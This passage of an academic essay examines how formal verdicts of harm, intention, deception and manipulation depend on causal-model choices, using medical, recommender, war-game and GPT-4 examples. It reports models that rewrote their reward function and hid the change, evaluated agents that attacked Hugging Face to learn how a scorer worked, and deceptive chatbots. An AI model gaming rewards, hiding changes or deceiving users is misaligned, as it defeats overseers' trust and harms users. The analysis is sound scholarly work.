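For both treatments, expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The second and third rows of the table therefore differ by 0.3 in every case. A trial can measure this difference, but not the expected benefit or expected harm separately.

That is enough for an agent that gives harm and benefit equal weight. Richens and colleagues want agents to be able to give harm more weight, so they define a harm-penalized utility,

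V = U − λh,

where λ is the agent's harm aversion. With λ = 1, the agent accepts one more unit of harm only for at least two more units of benefit. Treatment 2 then has an expected score of 0.8 if its expected harm is 0, 0.7 if it is 0.1, and 0.6 if it is 0.2. No treatment scores 0.5, so the agent treats the patient in all three cases. With λ = 2, the scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. An agent that assumes the highest possible harm would then withhold a treatment that raises survival from 50% to 80%.

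If the model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper bound on harm, which ensures the agent never accepts more harm for a given benefit than λ allows. But in their own example the upper bound is 0.2 for both treatments, so a cautious agent would score them the same, although the measure was meant to tell them apart.

Richens and colleagues also argue that designers cannot get reliable harm aversion from an objective without counterfactuals. They call an objective factual if it is the expected value of some function of the action, circumstances and actual outcome. An action is strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They prove three results:

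- Maximizing the expected harm-penalized utility, with λ > 0, never selects a strictly harmful action (Theorem 2).
- For an agent that maximizes expected utility, some change in how outcomes arise can make a strictly harmful action optimal (Theorem 3).
- The same is true of every factual objective (Theorem 4).

Theorem 3 requires the utilities of the default action and one other action to overlap, meaning that the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of the other. Theorem 4 requires this for the default action and two other actions. These conditions are mild, but the theorems show only that a harmful change exists, not that it is likely.

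To prove Theorem 4, Richens and colleagues construct two environments. Each action has the same outcome probabilities in both, and the environments differ only in how a person's outcomes under different actions are correlated. One action is more harmful than another in the first environment and less harmful in the second. A factual objective scores each action the same in both environments, so it must allow the more harmful choice in one of them.

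But an agent retrained in either environment would also see the same data. It could maximize the harm-penalized utility only if it already knew which environment it was in. Theorem 2 therefore presupposes a correct model, including its cross-world assumptions.

Theorem 4 also requires that the agent cannot simply choose the default action, a restriction that appears only in the proof. Without it, an objective that always rewards the default is a counterexample. Such an objective is factual but never strictly harmful, because the default has zero harm compared with itself.

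### The dose of an antipsychotic

Richens and colleagues apply the harm penalty to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. They use a model from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* by Crippa and Orsini (2016), who pooled five clinical trials. The improvement in a patient's symptoms at a dose of a milligrams per day is

y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε₀,

where f is a fixed curve, θ₁ and θ₂ vary randomly around their averages, and ε₀ is the remaining noise. The default is a dose of zero. The average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg a day, but with λ = 100 the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues report that a lower dose can reduce the expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the treatment effect.

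In their Appendix J, every noise term has the same value at all doses, so ε₀ is the same with and without the drug and cancels when they calculate harm. The drug can therefore make a patient worse off only through variation in θ₁ and θ₂. From their parameters, we calculate an expected harm of about 0.005 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, compared with an average improvement of 10.4 points.

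Suppose instead that ε₀ is independent at each dose. The distribution of outcomes at any one dose stays the same, so trials that give each patient a single dose could not detect the difference. In the five trials, the standard deviation of patients' improvement was between about 18 and 29 points. If ε₀ has a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 7 points, and the best dose with λ = 100 is zero. Neither assumption is realistic. A patient who would do badly without the drug would probably also tend to do badly with it, but these trials cannot show how strong that tendency is.

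The variances that Richens and colleagues use for θ₁ and θ₂ in the illustration, 0.03 and 0.10, describe the uncertainty in Crippa and Orsini's estimated average curve, not how much patients differ from each other. Richens and colleagues also treat θ₁ and θ₂ as independent for simplicity, although Crippa and Orsini report a covariance of −0.05. If we include this covariance and keep ε₀ the same at every dose, the expected harm at 19.3 mg almost disappears, and that dose remains the best even with λ = 100. The reduction to 17.3 mg is therefore not evidence that the higher dose harms more patients.

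### What can narrow the range

Knowledge of the mechanism sometimes justifies a cross-world assumption. In another example from Richens and colleagues, an AI assistant manages an investment for Alice. Her return has a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100, and the assistant can make a trade that adds $10 to it. The trade does no harm if the market moves the same way with or without it, which is a reasonable assumption for a small trade. If the returns with and without the trade were treated as independent, the expected harm would be about $52.

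For patients, additional measurements can help determine the harm. If a blood test could identify the robust patients in the two-treatment example, and the paper's model is right, a trial would show that all of them survive untreated but only 80% survive with treatment 2. Treatment 2 therefore kills a fifth of the robust half, so its harm is exactly 0.1. All robust patients survive with treatment 1, so its harm is 0. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) shows that a less informative test can also narrow the range of possible harm. Without such information, a trial determines the harm only if the outcome of at least one option is certain.

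A survey of patients who choose for themselves can also help. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, imagine a drug trial in which 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, among both men and women. In a later survey, 70% of each sex choose to take the drug. Among men, the survival rate is 70% both for those who take it and for those who avoid it. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who avoid it.

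In the survey, 70% of men survive, and each of them either would have survived without the drug or was saved by it. Only 21% of men would survive without the drug, so it would save at least 70 − 21 = 49%. It cannot save more than the 49% who survive with it in the trial, so it would save exactly 49%. The average gain in survival is only 28 percentage points, so the drug would also kill 49 − 28 = 21% of men.

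Any woman whom the drug could save either took it and lived or avoided it and died. These groups make up 18.9% and 9% of the women in the survey, so the drug could save at most 27.9% of women. The gain among women in the trial, which equals the share the drug saves minus the share it kills, was also 27.9 points before rounding, so the drug harms none of them.

These results require the trial and the survey to cover the same population. They also require a patient's response to be the same whether she chose the drug or a researcher assigned it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinicians rarely rely on this assumption, because taking part in a trial can create fears and expectations that change the response. Mueller and Pearl also chose numbers that shrink each range to a single value, which does not happen in general.

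### Should individual counterfactuals guide treatment?

Mueller and Pearl argue that patients have good reason to care about more than average effects. Suppose 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may have no effect on who dies, or it may save 10% and kill a different 10%. If it also relieves pain, everyone would want it in the first case, but many people would refuse it in the second.

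Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". They argue that a patient's two potential outcomes have a clear meaning only if the world is deterministic, and that even then doctors have to decide with the information they have. Their main objection is ethical. Giving each patient the treatment with the best chance of recovery, based on what doctors know about the patient, maximizes the number of recoveries, so any rule that picks a different treatment from the same information leads to fewer. In the two-treatment example, an agent with λ = 2 that assumes a harm of 0.2 would withhold treatment 2, and 300 more of every 1,000 patients would die.

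Sarvet and Stensrud make the same point about deaths in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023). They also doubt that the counterfactual approach fits medical ethics and law as naturally as its supporters claim. In their reply to Mueller and Pearl, *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), they argue that the example of men and women compares the two approaches unfairly, because only the counterfactual analysis uses the survey. They prove that the two approaches always agree about harm under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions if both use the same information.

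We can check this by dividing patients according to whether they would choose the drug. For example, 70% of the men who avoid it survive untreated. They are 30% of all men, so they account for the whole 21% survival rate without the drug in the trial. The men who would choose the drug must therefore all die without it. The same reasoning gives the other survival rates:

| Group | Survival with the drug | Survival without the drug |
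|---|---|---|
| Men who would take it (70%) | 70% | 0% |
| Men who would avoid it (30%) | 0% | 70% |
| Women who would take it (70%) | 27% | 0% |
| Women who would avoid it (30%) | 100% | 70% |

Average effects within these groups show that doctors should not give the drug to men who would avoid it, so nobody has to know both outcomes for any one man. But the agreement helps only when such groups can be found. Survival rates alone do not show whether treatment 2 harms anyone, whichever approach one prefers.

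*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) accepts that individual outcomes cannot generally be learned without an assumption linking them. It still recommends using the rate of harm alongside average effects, because a treatment that helps on average may harm some patients.

Part of this dispute is about values, because some people think that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, show which values can guide decisions without a cross-world assumption. They assume that every option was possible for every type of patient in the data, and that no hidden factor influenced both the choice and the outcome. One can then estimate the difference in average loss between any two policies if and only if the loss is additive. An additive loss is a sum of terms that each depend on a single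 potential outcome, plus a term that is the same for every decision.

For a treatment a, the harm penalty is λY₀(1 − Y_a), where Y₀ is survival without the treatment and Y_a is survival with it. This product depends on both outcomes at once, so the loss is additive only if λ = 0. With binary outcomes, Koch and Imai can make every loss additive by assuming that outcomes respond to treatment in only one direction. For example, they can assume that treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it, but this rules out the harm being penalized.

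With two options, every additive loss ranks policies the same way as some loss that ignores counterfactual outcomes. With three or more, an additive loss can produce rankings that no such loss produces. For example, a judge may release a defendant, order supervision or detain him until trial. Data can support a penalty for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released, because the penalty depends only on the outcome under release. An extra penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented depends on the outcomes under both release and supervision, so it needs a cross-world assumption.

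Other researchers keep the harm penalty and accept a range of answers. Koch and Imai report that in 2024 Li and Pearl extended the bounds to decisions with more than two treatments.

### When chance is part of the model

Pearl assumes that chance in a causal model reflects missing information, so that adding hidden variables can always make the model deterministic. In *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2024), Beckers drops the requirement that an intervention has exactly one result in each context. He expected this to offer a middle ground in the dispute over personalized decisions.

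In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) agrees with Dawid that some models have no realistic deterministic version, but agrees with Pearl that counterfactuals can still have probabilities. He considers causally complete models, which leave out no cause of any endogenous variable. In these models, a person's potential outcomes must be independent given the model's variables, because any remaining dependence between them would require an omitted cause.

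If we apply this to a model that contains only treatment and survival, and assume the model is complete, the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for both treatments. If we add robustness, resistance and allergy as variables, treatment 1 again has an expected harm of 0 and treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1. Which answer is right for treatment 1 now depends on whether the smaller model is complete, and a trial that measures only survival cannot establish that.

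Beckers accepts that completeness may be very hard to establish in practice. He expects his approach to be most useful for systems that people have built, such as manufacturing processes and computer programs, including AI systems.

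## How verdicts of intent depend on the model

Two formal definitions are designed to distinguish the outcomes an agent intended from side effects, based on what the agent would have preferred to do if the outcome had been certain anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to collect the money, because he would rather leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would still start the fire even if the car were certain to burn.

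The example comes from *The Reasons that Agents Act* by Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024). Their definition of intent builds on the one in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018).

### Two definitions of intention

Let a be the action the agent took and O a set of outcome variables. Write EU(a) for the expected utility of a, averaged over the models and contexts that the agent considers possible. Write EU(a′ | O as under a) for the expected utility of another action a′ if the variables in O still took the values that a would give them. According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the agent intends to affect O by doing a if some set O′ that includes O meets two conditions:

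- EU(a) ≤ EU(a′ | O′ as under a) for at least one a′ in the reference set.
- No smaller part of O′, including the empty set, meets the first condition.

The definition uses the larger set O′ because an agent can have several reasons for acting. In one of the paper's examples, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. Each death is worth 50 to him. If we suppose that the risk of jail lowers his expected utility by 10, planting the bomb has an expected utility of 90. If only one of the deaths were certain whatever he did, doing nothing would be worth 50, so planting the bomb would still be better. If both were certain, doing nothing would be worth 100, which is more than 90. Louis therefore intends to affect both. If instead Rufus's death is worth 100 and Sibella's is worth nothing, making Rufus's death certain is enough to make doing nothing better, and the second condition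 excludes Sibella's.

A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add conditions for intending a particular outcome. An agent intends to bring about O = o by performing action a if it intends to affect O, believes that a could result in o, and believes that a could not result in any value of O with a higher expected utility.

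Ward and colleagues object to this last step. Suppose a video recommender gets its best score when the user falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot make the user fall asleep. Under the earlier definition, it intends only for the user to fall asleep with the app running. It does not intend for the user to watch while awake, even though it chose the video for that purpose.

Their own definition holds outcomes fixed only in selected contexts. Let π be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of O in a context if there is a policy π′ in the reference set, and a set Y of variables that includes O, such that

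E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U | Y as under π in the contexts W].

Here W lists, for each variable in Y, the contexts in which that variable is held fixed. The context in question must be among those listed for O, and no smaller choice of Y or W may satisfy the inequality. For example, suppose a spy sends false signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west. The spy intends the submarines to go east only in the contexts where the mines are in the east. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine enters the minefield by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause that.

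Besides the equations, both definitions need outcome variables, a reference set, a utility function and the agent's beliefs. Beliefs matter because the model is normally the agent's subjective model. In a story that both papers discuss, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The true model would treat the pedestrian's death and the uncle's death as the same outcome. In Louis's model, the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian.

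### Outrage, clicks and polarisation

A simpler recommender illustrates how the choice of variables matters. It can show a user plain content (A = 0) or outrage content (A = 1). In this case, it shows outrage content, and the user clicks (C = 1) and the user's views become more polarised (P = 1). Neither would have happened with plain content. The recommender's utility is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and the reference set contains only plain content.

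Suppose the click (C) and the polarisation (P) are separate effects of showing outrage content (A), so C = A and P = A. Showing the content gives a utility of 1. If we set A to 0 but hold C at 1, the utility is still 1, so the recommender intended the click. If we hold P at 1 instead, there is no click and the utility is 0. Holding both at 1 also gives a utility of 1, but the second condition excludes that set because holding C alone is enough. The recommender therefore did not intend the polarisation.

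A modeler could merge C and P into a single variable R, where R = 1 means "a click and polarisation" and R = 0 means neither. In this model, R = A and the utility is 1 if R = 1. If R were held at 1, plain content would be just as good, so the recommender intended R = 1, which includes polarisation.

In the chain model, P = A and C = P, so the user clicks because the content has polarised them. If we set A to 0 and hold P at 1, the user still clicks and the utility is 1. The recommender therefore intended the polarisation as a means. It also intended the click, since setting A to 0 and holding C at 1 also gives a utility of 1.

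| Model | Equations | Intended the click? | Intended the polarisation? | Click if A = 1 and P is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | C = A, P = A | yes | no | yes |
| Merged | R = A | yes, as part of R | yes, as part of R | cannot be asked |
| Chain | P = A, C = P | yes | yes | no |

All three models make the same predictions about what happens when the recommender shows either kind of content. An experimenter could tell the separate-effects model from the chain model by showing outrage content while preventing polarisation, since the user would then click only in the separate-effects model. The experimenter could also polarise the user by some other means and then show plain content, which leads to a click only in the chain model.

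The merged model cannot express either experiment, because it has no separate variable for polarisation that can be set while the click is left to respond. Giving R four values, one for each combination of click and polarisation, does not help, because setting R to "click without polarisation" fixes the click, which is the outcome the experiment is meant to test. The verdict also stays the same with four values, because the definition holds R at its value under outrage content, which includes polarisation. Merging the two variables therefore changes the verdict even when no information is lost, as with the variable Hit in the model of Bob's car.

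Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Part of the dependence on the model can therefore be seen from the arrows alone. The separate-effects model has no path from P to the utility, so the recommender cannot intend the polarisation, whatever numbers are chosen. The chain model has such a path, and in the merged model the only path runs through R. They also prove a weaker converse, that for any graph with such a path, some set of equations makes the outcome intended.

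The experiment on users would show which model is true of them, but the verdict of intent depends on the model the recommender uses, which has to be established separately. A recommender that had learned the separate-effects model would not have intended the polarisation, even if users in fact click because they are polarised.

Adding a variable can also create an intention. In an example that Beckers suggested to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a student studies for an exam, which gets her good grades, and the grades get her a job. Studying lowers her utility by 1, and the grades and the job each add 10, for a total of 19. If she were certain to get good grades even without studying, she would also get the job, so not studying would give her 20, which is more than 19. If only the job were certain, not studying would give her 10, which is less than 19. She therefore intends to get good grades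 but, oddly, does not intend to get the job.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner correct this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment she gets from good grades. The sense of accomplishment and the job now form a smallest set that removes her reason to study, so she intends both. This works only if the modeler also moves the 10 units of utility from the grades to the sense of accomplishment. The definition by Ward and colleagues also requires that no smaller set will do, so it gives the same odd result in the model without the added variable.

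### How close is too close?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same dependence in the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. In the basic version, the person who pulls the lever does not intend the man's death. They would have no reason to pull it if the five were safe anyway, but they would still have a reason if the man were certain to die and the five were still in danger.

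In the loop version, the side track rejoins the main track, and the trolley stops before reaching the five only because it hits the man. One model has separate variables for the trolley hitting him (TH), his death (D) and the trolley stopping (TS), with D = TH and TS = TH. In this model, the agent counts as intending to hit the man but not to kill him. If the modeler leaves out TH and writes TS = D, the agent counts as intending to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider the smaller model appropriate for an agent who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

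That matters for the doctrine of double effect. As they summarise it, an action is permissible if the agent intends its good effects, the agent does not intend its bad effects as either an end or a means, and the good outweighs the bad. Philosophers have long worried about the closeness problem: an agent could describe the means so narrowly that almost no harm would count as intended. In a well-known case from Philippa Foot, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the people trapped behind him can escape drowning only by using dynamite. They might claim that they intended only to blow him to pieces and merely foresaw that he would die.

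Foot's answer was that the two events are too close to separate. In a causal model, this means representing both with one variable, which requires a rule for when events are close enough. Halpern and Hitchcock's ban on logically related variables provides part of that rule. It arguably applies to being blown to pieces and dying, but it does not apply to being hit by a trolley and dying, because people can survive collisions. Clicks and polarisation are also logically independent, so closeness is no reason to merge them in the recommender's model.

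John Finnis, Germain Grisez and Joseph Boyle accept the narrow description. On their view, an agent may cause a death without intending it, even when the death immediately follows from what he does intend, though the act may still be wrong for other reasons. In the loop case, they could keep TH and D as separate variables and accept the verdict.

Warren Quinn instead changed the doctrine to ask whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something that serves the agent's purpose, foreseeing that it will harm the victim. In the loop model, the agent intends TH and foresees that it causes D, so Quinn's objection applies however finely the modeler separates the collision from the death. In the basic version, the objection does not apply because hitting the man does not serve the agent's purpose.

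Quinn's question would also make it important whether the click causes the polarisation. Suppose it does, because people who click then read the article, so C = A and P = C. The recommender still intends only the click, but it now intends to involve the user in something that harms him, whereas in the separate-effects model the click does not cause the polarisation.

Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon reject the idea that an act's permissibility depends directly on the agent's intentions. If they are right, whether to split or merge variables in the causal model matters less for what an agent may do, though it can still matter for how we judge the agent.

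The law also limits the problem by sometimes counting side effects that were almost certain to follow from what someone intended. Ward and colleagues, following the legal scholar Hal Ashton, call this indirect intent. Someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends to kill the passengers. Under this broader notion, polarisation counts in the separate-effects model too, provided that the recommender's own model includes P. Without P, the recommender could not have foreseen polarisation. Both formal definitions cover only direct intent.

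### What the agent's choice is compared with

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deliberately leave the reference set open. They show that including every other action the agent could have taken, which is one obvious choice, can give the wrong answer. In their example, Daniel, a philanthropist, can run a program that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, run one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, or do nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him and either program costs 1 to run, so he picks the first program, for a net value of 8.

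If the reference set contains only doing nothing, the definition implies that Daniel intended to support both schools and clinics, since neither benefit alone would make up for giving up the program. If the set also contains the second program, the definition implies that he intended to support only schools. If the 5 schools were certain, the second program would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, which is more than the 8 from the program he chose. If the 4 clinics were certain, it would be worth only 2 + 4 − 1 = 5.

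Whether someone intended an outcome can depend on which alternative we compare their action with. A man can take one of two jobs that each pay $1,000. The first would impress his girlfriend, and the second would please his parents. He takes the first. If we compare this with having no job, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her. If his parents expected him to take the second job and we compare the first with that, he intended only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

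In the other example, a man can save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, save George and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. He saves George. He intended only to save George if the reference set contains only doing nothing, but he also intended to keep his shoes clean if the set includes saving Tom and Jim.

| Action taken | Reference set | What the agent intended to affect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 schools, 4 clinics | do nothing | schools and clinics |
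| 5 schools, 4 clinics | do nothing; 2 schools, 5 clinics | schools |
| job that impresses his girlfriend | no job | income and girlfriend's opinion |
| job that impresses his girlfriend | job that pleases his parents | girlfriend's opinion |
| save George | do nothing | George's survival |
| save George | save Tom and Jim | George's survival and the shoes |

The choice of reference set can also reverse the verdict on polarisation. Suppose that users click only if a story polarises them and has a catchy headline, so C = min(P, T), where T = 1 for a catchy headline. The recommender shows an outrage story with a catchy headline. If the alternative is a plain story with an equally catchy headline, holding P at 1 in that alternative produces the click, so the recommender intended the polarisation. If the alternative is an outrage story with a dull headline, P is already 1 and only the headline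 makes a difference, so the recommender intended the catchy headline and the click, but not the polarisation. A platform that treated outrage stories as its normal feed could use the second comparison to deny any intent to polarise, much as a doctor who follows the guidelines does no harm relative to the guidelines.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including the default action and whatever society regards as the moral choice. They accept that people may disagree about which actions those are, and therefore about which model is right.

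Their definition is also sensitive to ties. Ward and colleagues give an example in which a user likes either comedy or drama, with equal probability, and the recommender knows which. The recommender can show the preferred genre or addictive content, and the user watches either way. Ward and colleagues conclude that a recommender that shows addictive content intends the user to watch.

But if the reference set contains only the policy of showing the preferred genre, the recommender intended no outcome under either definition, because that policy is already as good as showing addictive content and so the empty set satisfies the inequality. If the reference set contains only the policy of always showing comedy, which works half of the time, the recommender intended to get the user to watch under both definitions. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it intended this in the contexts where the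 user prefers drama.

The definitions give different verdicts if the reference set contains both policies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require that no alternative in the set be as good as π unless the outcome is held fixed, so the equally good policy removes the intention. Ward and colleagues' inequality compares π with one alternative at a time. Read that way, adding policies to the reference set can create intentions but never remove them, just as adding actions to the range can create harm but never remove it. A company accused of intending to hook its users would therefore want a large reference set under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition and a small one under Ward and colleagues'.

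Whether an agent performed an action intentionally depends on the range of the action variable, even before any outcome is considered. For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an action was intentional only if the model allows at least one alternative and the action was at least as good as each of them. They apply this to someone who acts with a gun to his head. He acted intentionally if the model allows him to refuse and die, but not if the modeler counts the demanded act as the only feasible one.

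A backup that is certain to succeed causes a further difficulty. In a case from Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that Jones intended to kill Smith even if Black was certain to succeed. Their definition gives this verdict if Jones did not know about Black. But if Jones knew that Smith would die either way and cared only about whether Smith died, poisoning him was no better than holding back, so under the definition Jones did not intend to affect Smith's death. The poisoning would still be an actual cause of the death, for the same reason that Suzy's throw broke the window while Billy stood ready.

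### Testing for intent from behaviour

Researchers cannot usually read an AI system's beliefs and utilities directly, so Ward and colleagues also define a behavioural test. Let Γ(M) be the policy that the system follows in model M. If it follows π in M, and M′ is the model in which the variables in Y keep the values that π gives them in the chosen contexts, the system behaviourally intends those outcomes if

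Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M′),

and no smaller set of variables or contexts would change its policy. In other words, one guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does.

Here M is the observer's model of the environment. Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with their subjective definition if the system acts optimally under every intervention and gives up an alternative policy only for strictly higher utility. Without those assumptions, the test is very permissive. A thermostat stops heating once something else guarantees a warm room, so it would count as intending to warm the room.

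Ward and colleagues first apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a player runs through a level to reach a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of an agent trained on this version, it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not, on its own, a sufficient reason for the agent's policy. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, so it intended to get the coin.

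During standard training, reaching the coin and reaching the end always occurred together, so a model with one variable for both would have fitted everything the agent did. Moving the coin was the intervention that separated them. The experiment on outrage content would separate clicks from polarisation in the same way.

The researchers then tested GPT-4 by adding a sentence to a prompt and checking whether the meaning of the answer changed. When they asked about chewing aspirin during a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. After they added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek help.

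In another trial, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept going if the user said "apple" instead. When it was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user toward "monkey" first and then moved on. By the paper's test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "monkey" as a means of getting them to say "banana".

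In a further trial, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French into English, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Since its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. The researchers did not want to take this result at face value.

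Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, in which case it was like Louis, who did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have recognised the text from the start, and the added sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and harmless. They say GPT-4 taught the user unintentionally on the first explanation but may have done so intentionally on the second.

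Either way, the added sentence was a poor intervention on the user's knowledge, because it named the explosive as well as claiming that the user had the knowledge, and it should have changed only the knowledge. A better test would compare that prompt with one that names the explosive but doesn't mention what the user knows. If GPT-4 refused both, we could not infer from its refusals whether it had intended to teach the user. The ambulance trial is cleaner, but these were demonstrations with a handful of prompts on a model that is now old. Ward and colleagues also doubted how well terms such as "agent" and "policy" apply to language models.

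### Whose choice the model describes

Later work has also applied the same test of intention to developers' design of a system, rather than to the system itself. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) propose safety levels for research on deceptive algorithms and count an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. One of their own projects is a game character that works out what a player wants, inverts that profile and gives advice suited to the inverted one. Misleading the player is the reason for the inversion step, so it counts as intentional whatever the character's language model represents.

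The decision variable is now the developers' choice of design, the reference set consists of other designs, and the utilities and beliefs are the developers'. This can change the verdict on the recommender in either direction. Suppose its developers believe the chain model and choose to rank stories by expected clicks, knowing that this works by polarising people. They then intend the polarisation, even if the recommender only estimates the chance of a click for each story and has no variable for polarisation. If the developers never thought about polarisation, but the recommender learned that polarised users click more, the recommender may intend it although the developers do not.

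The design-level reading fits poorly with deception that nobody designed, which Starace and colleagues treat as a major reason for having safety levels. They give their highest level to a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, in which models trained on simpler ways of gaming their instructions later rewrote their own reward function and hid the change. If intent depends only on why developers chose the architecture, it is hard to say that anyone intended this last step. The safety level avoids this problem because it depends on what a mechanism could do, not on the researchers' purpose. But a system must meet the definition of deception, which includes intent, before it receives a level.

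In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

Stating that finding in terms of either definition would require a model with separate variables for whether the agents understood the scorer and whether they had the answer keys. The model would also need a reference set that included carrying on without the attack and, if the agents wanted to understand the scorer in order to get a better score, a variable for the score. The finding then implies that the agents would have had no reason to attack if they had already understood the scorer, but would still have had one if they had been given only the keys.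 In a model with a single variable for "information obtained from Hugging Face", they would have intended to get both the keys and an understanding of the scorer.

METR used the agents' messages and transcripts of their reasoning, which can suggest how the agents divided up these outcomes. The word "mainly" is harder to translate, because both definitions classify an outcome only as intended or not intended, with no degrees. If the agents also had some use for the keys, but understanding the scorer would have been enough to make them stop, the keys would not be intended under either definition.

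## How verdicts of manipulation and deception depend on the model

A common philosophical definition of deception is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. A formal version needs everything required to judge intent, plus a way to represent what each party believes. Starace and colleagues reviewed 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games and found that 39% gave no formal definition of deception.

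### Bluffing in a war game

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition that Ward developed with other colleagues for causal models of games. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition φ if three conditions hold:

- S intentionally causes T's decision.
- T believes φ, and φ is false.
- S does not believe φ.

Under a behavioural definition of belief, an agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

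In their war game, S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats. T sees this and decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 units of utility if T does not attack. It also gets 1 unit for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats.

Suppose S is weak. It defends, and T holds back. T would have done the same if it had observed that S was strong, but would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak, so T falsely believes that S is strong. S does not believe this, because it would defend no matter what it observed.

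We check intent by comparing S's policy with the honest policy of retreating when weak. Always defending has an expected utility of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, and the honest policy has 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If T were certain to hold back when S was weak, the honest policy's expected utility would rise to 3, which is more than the 2.9 from always defending. S therefore intended T to hold back, and it deceived T.

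That verdict depends on the reference set. If we compare S's policy only with always retreating, then always retreating would be worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1 even if T never attacked, which is less than 2.9. In that case, S did not intend T to hold back, so it did not deceive T.

The belief condition also depends on which decisions the model includes. Suppose a sales chatbot tells every customer that the car on offer has never been in an accident. One customer buys a car that has, without getting it inspected. Had he known about the accident, he would still have bought the car, but he would have paid for an inspection first, which would have lowered the price. If buying is his only decision in the model, he has no belief about accidents and the chatbot did not deceive him. If the model also includes the decision to inspect, he falsely believes that the car has never been in an accident.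 If the chatbot's utility is the sale price, it also intended him to skip the inspection, so it deceived him.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Manipulation is harder to define. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four concepts that existing definitions draw on, but does not propose a single definition. Each concept places different requirements on a causal model.

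| Condition | Question | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does influencing the person raise the system's reward? | a variable for the belief, preference or behaviour, on a path from the system's decision to its reward |
| Intent | Does the system influence the person as part of planning toward an objective? | the system's objective and beliefs, and a reference set |
| Covertness | Is the person unaware of how the system is trying to change them? | a variable for what the person knows |
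| Harm | Does the influence leave the person worse off? | the person's utility and a baseline |

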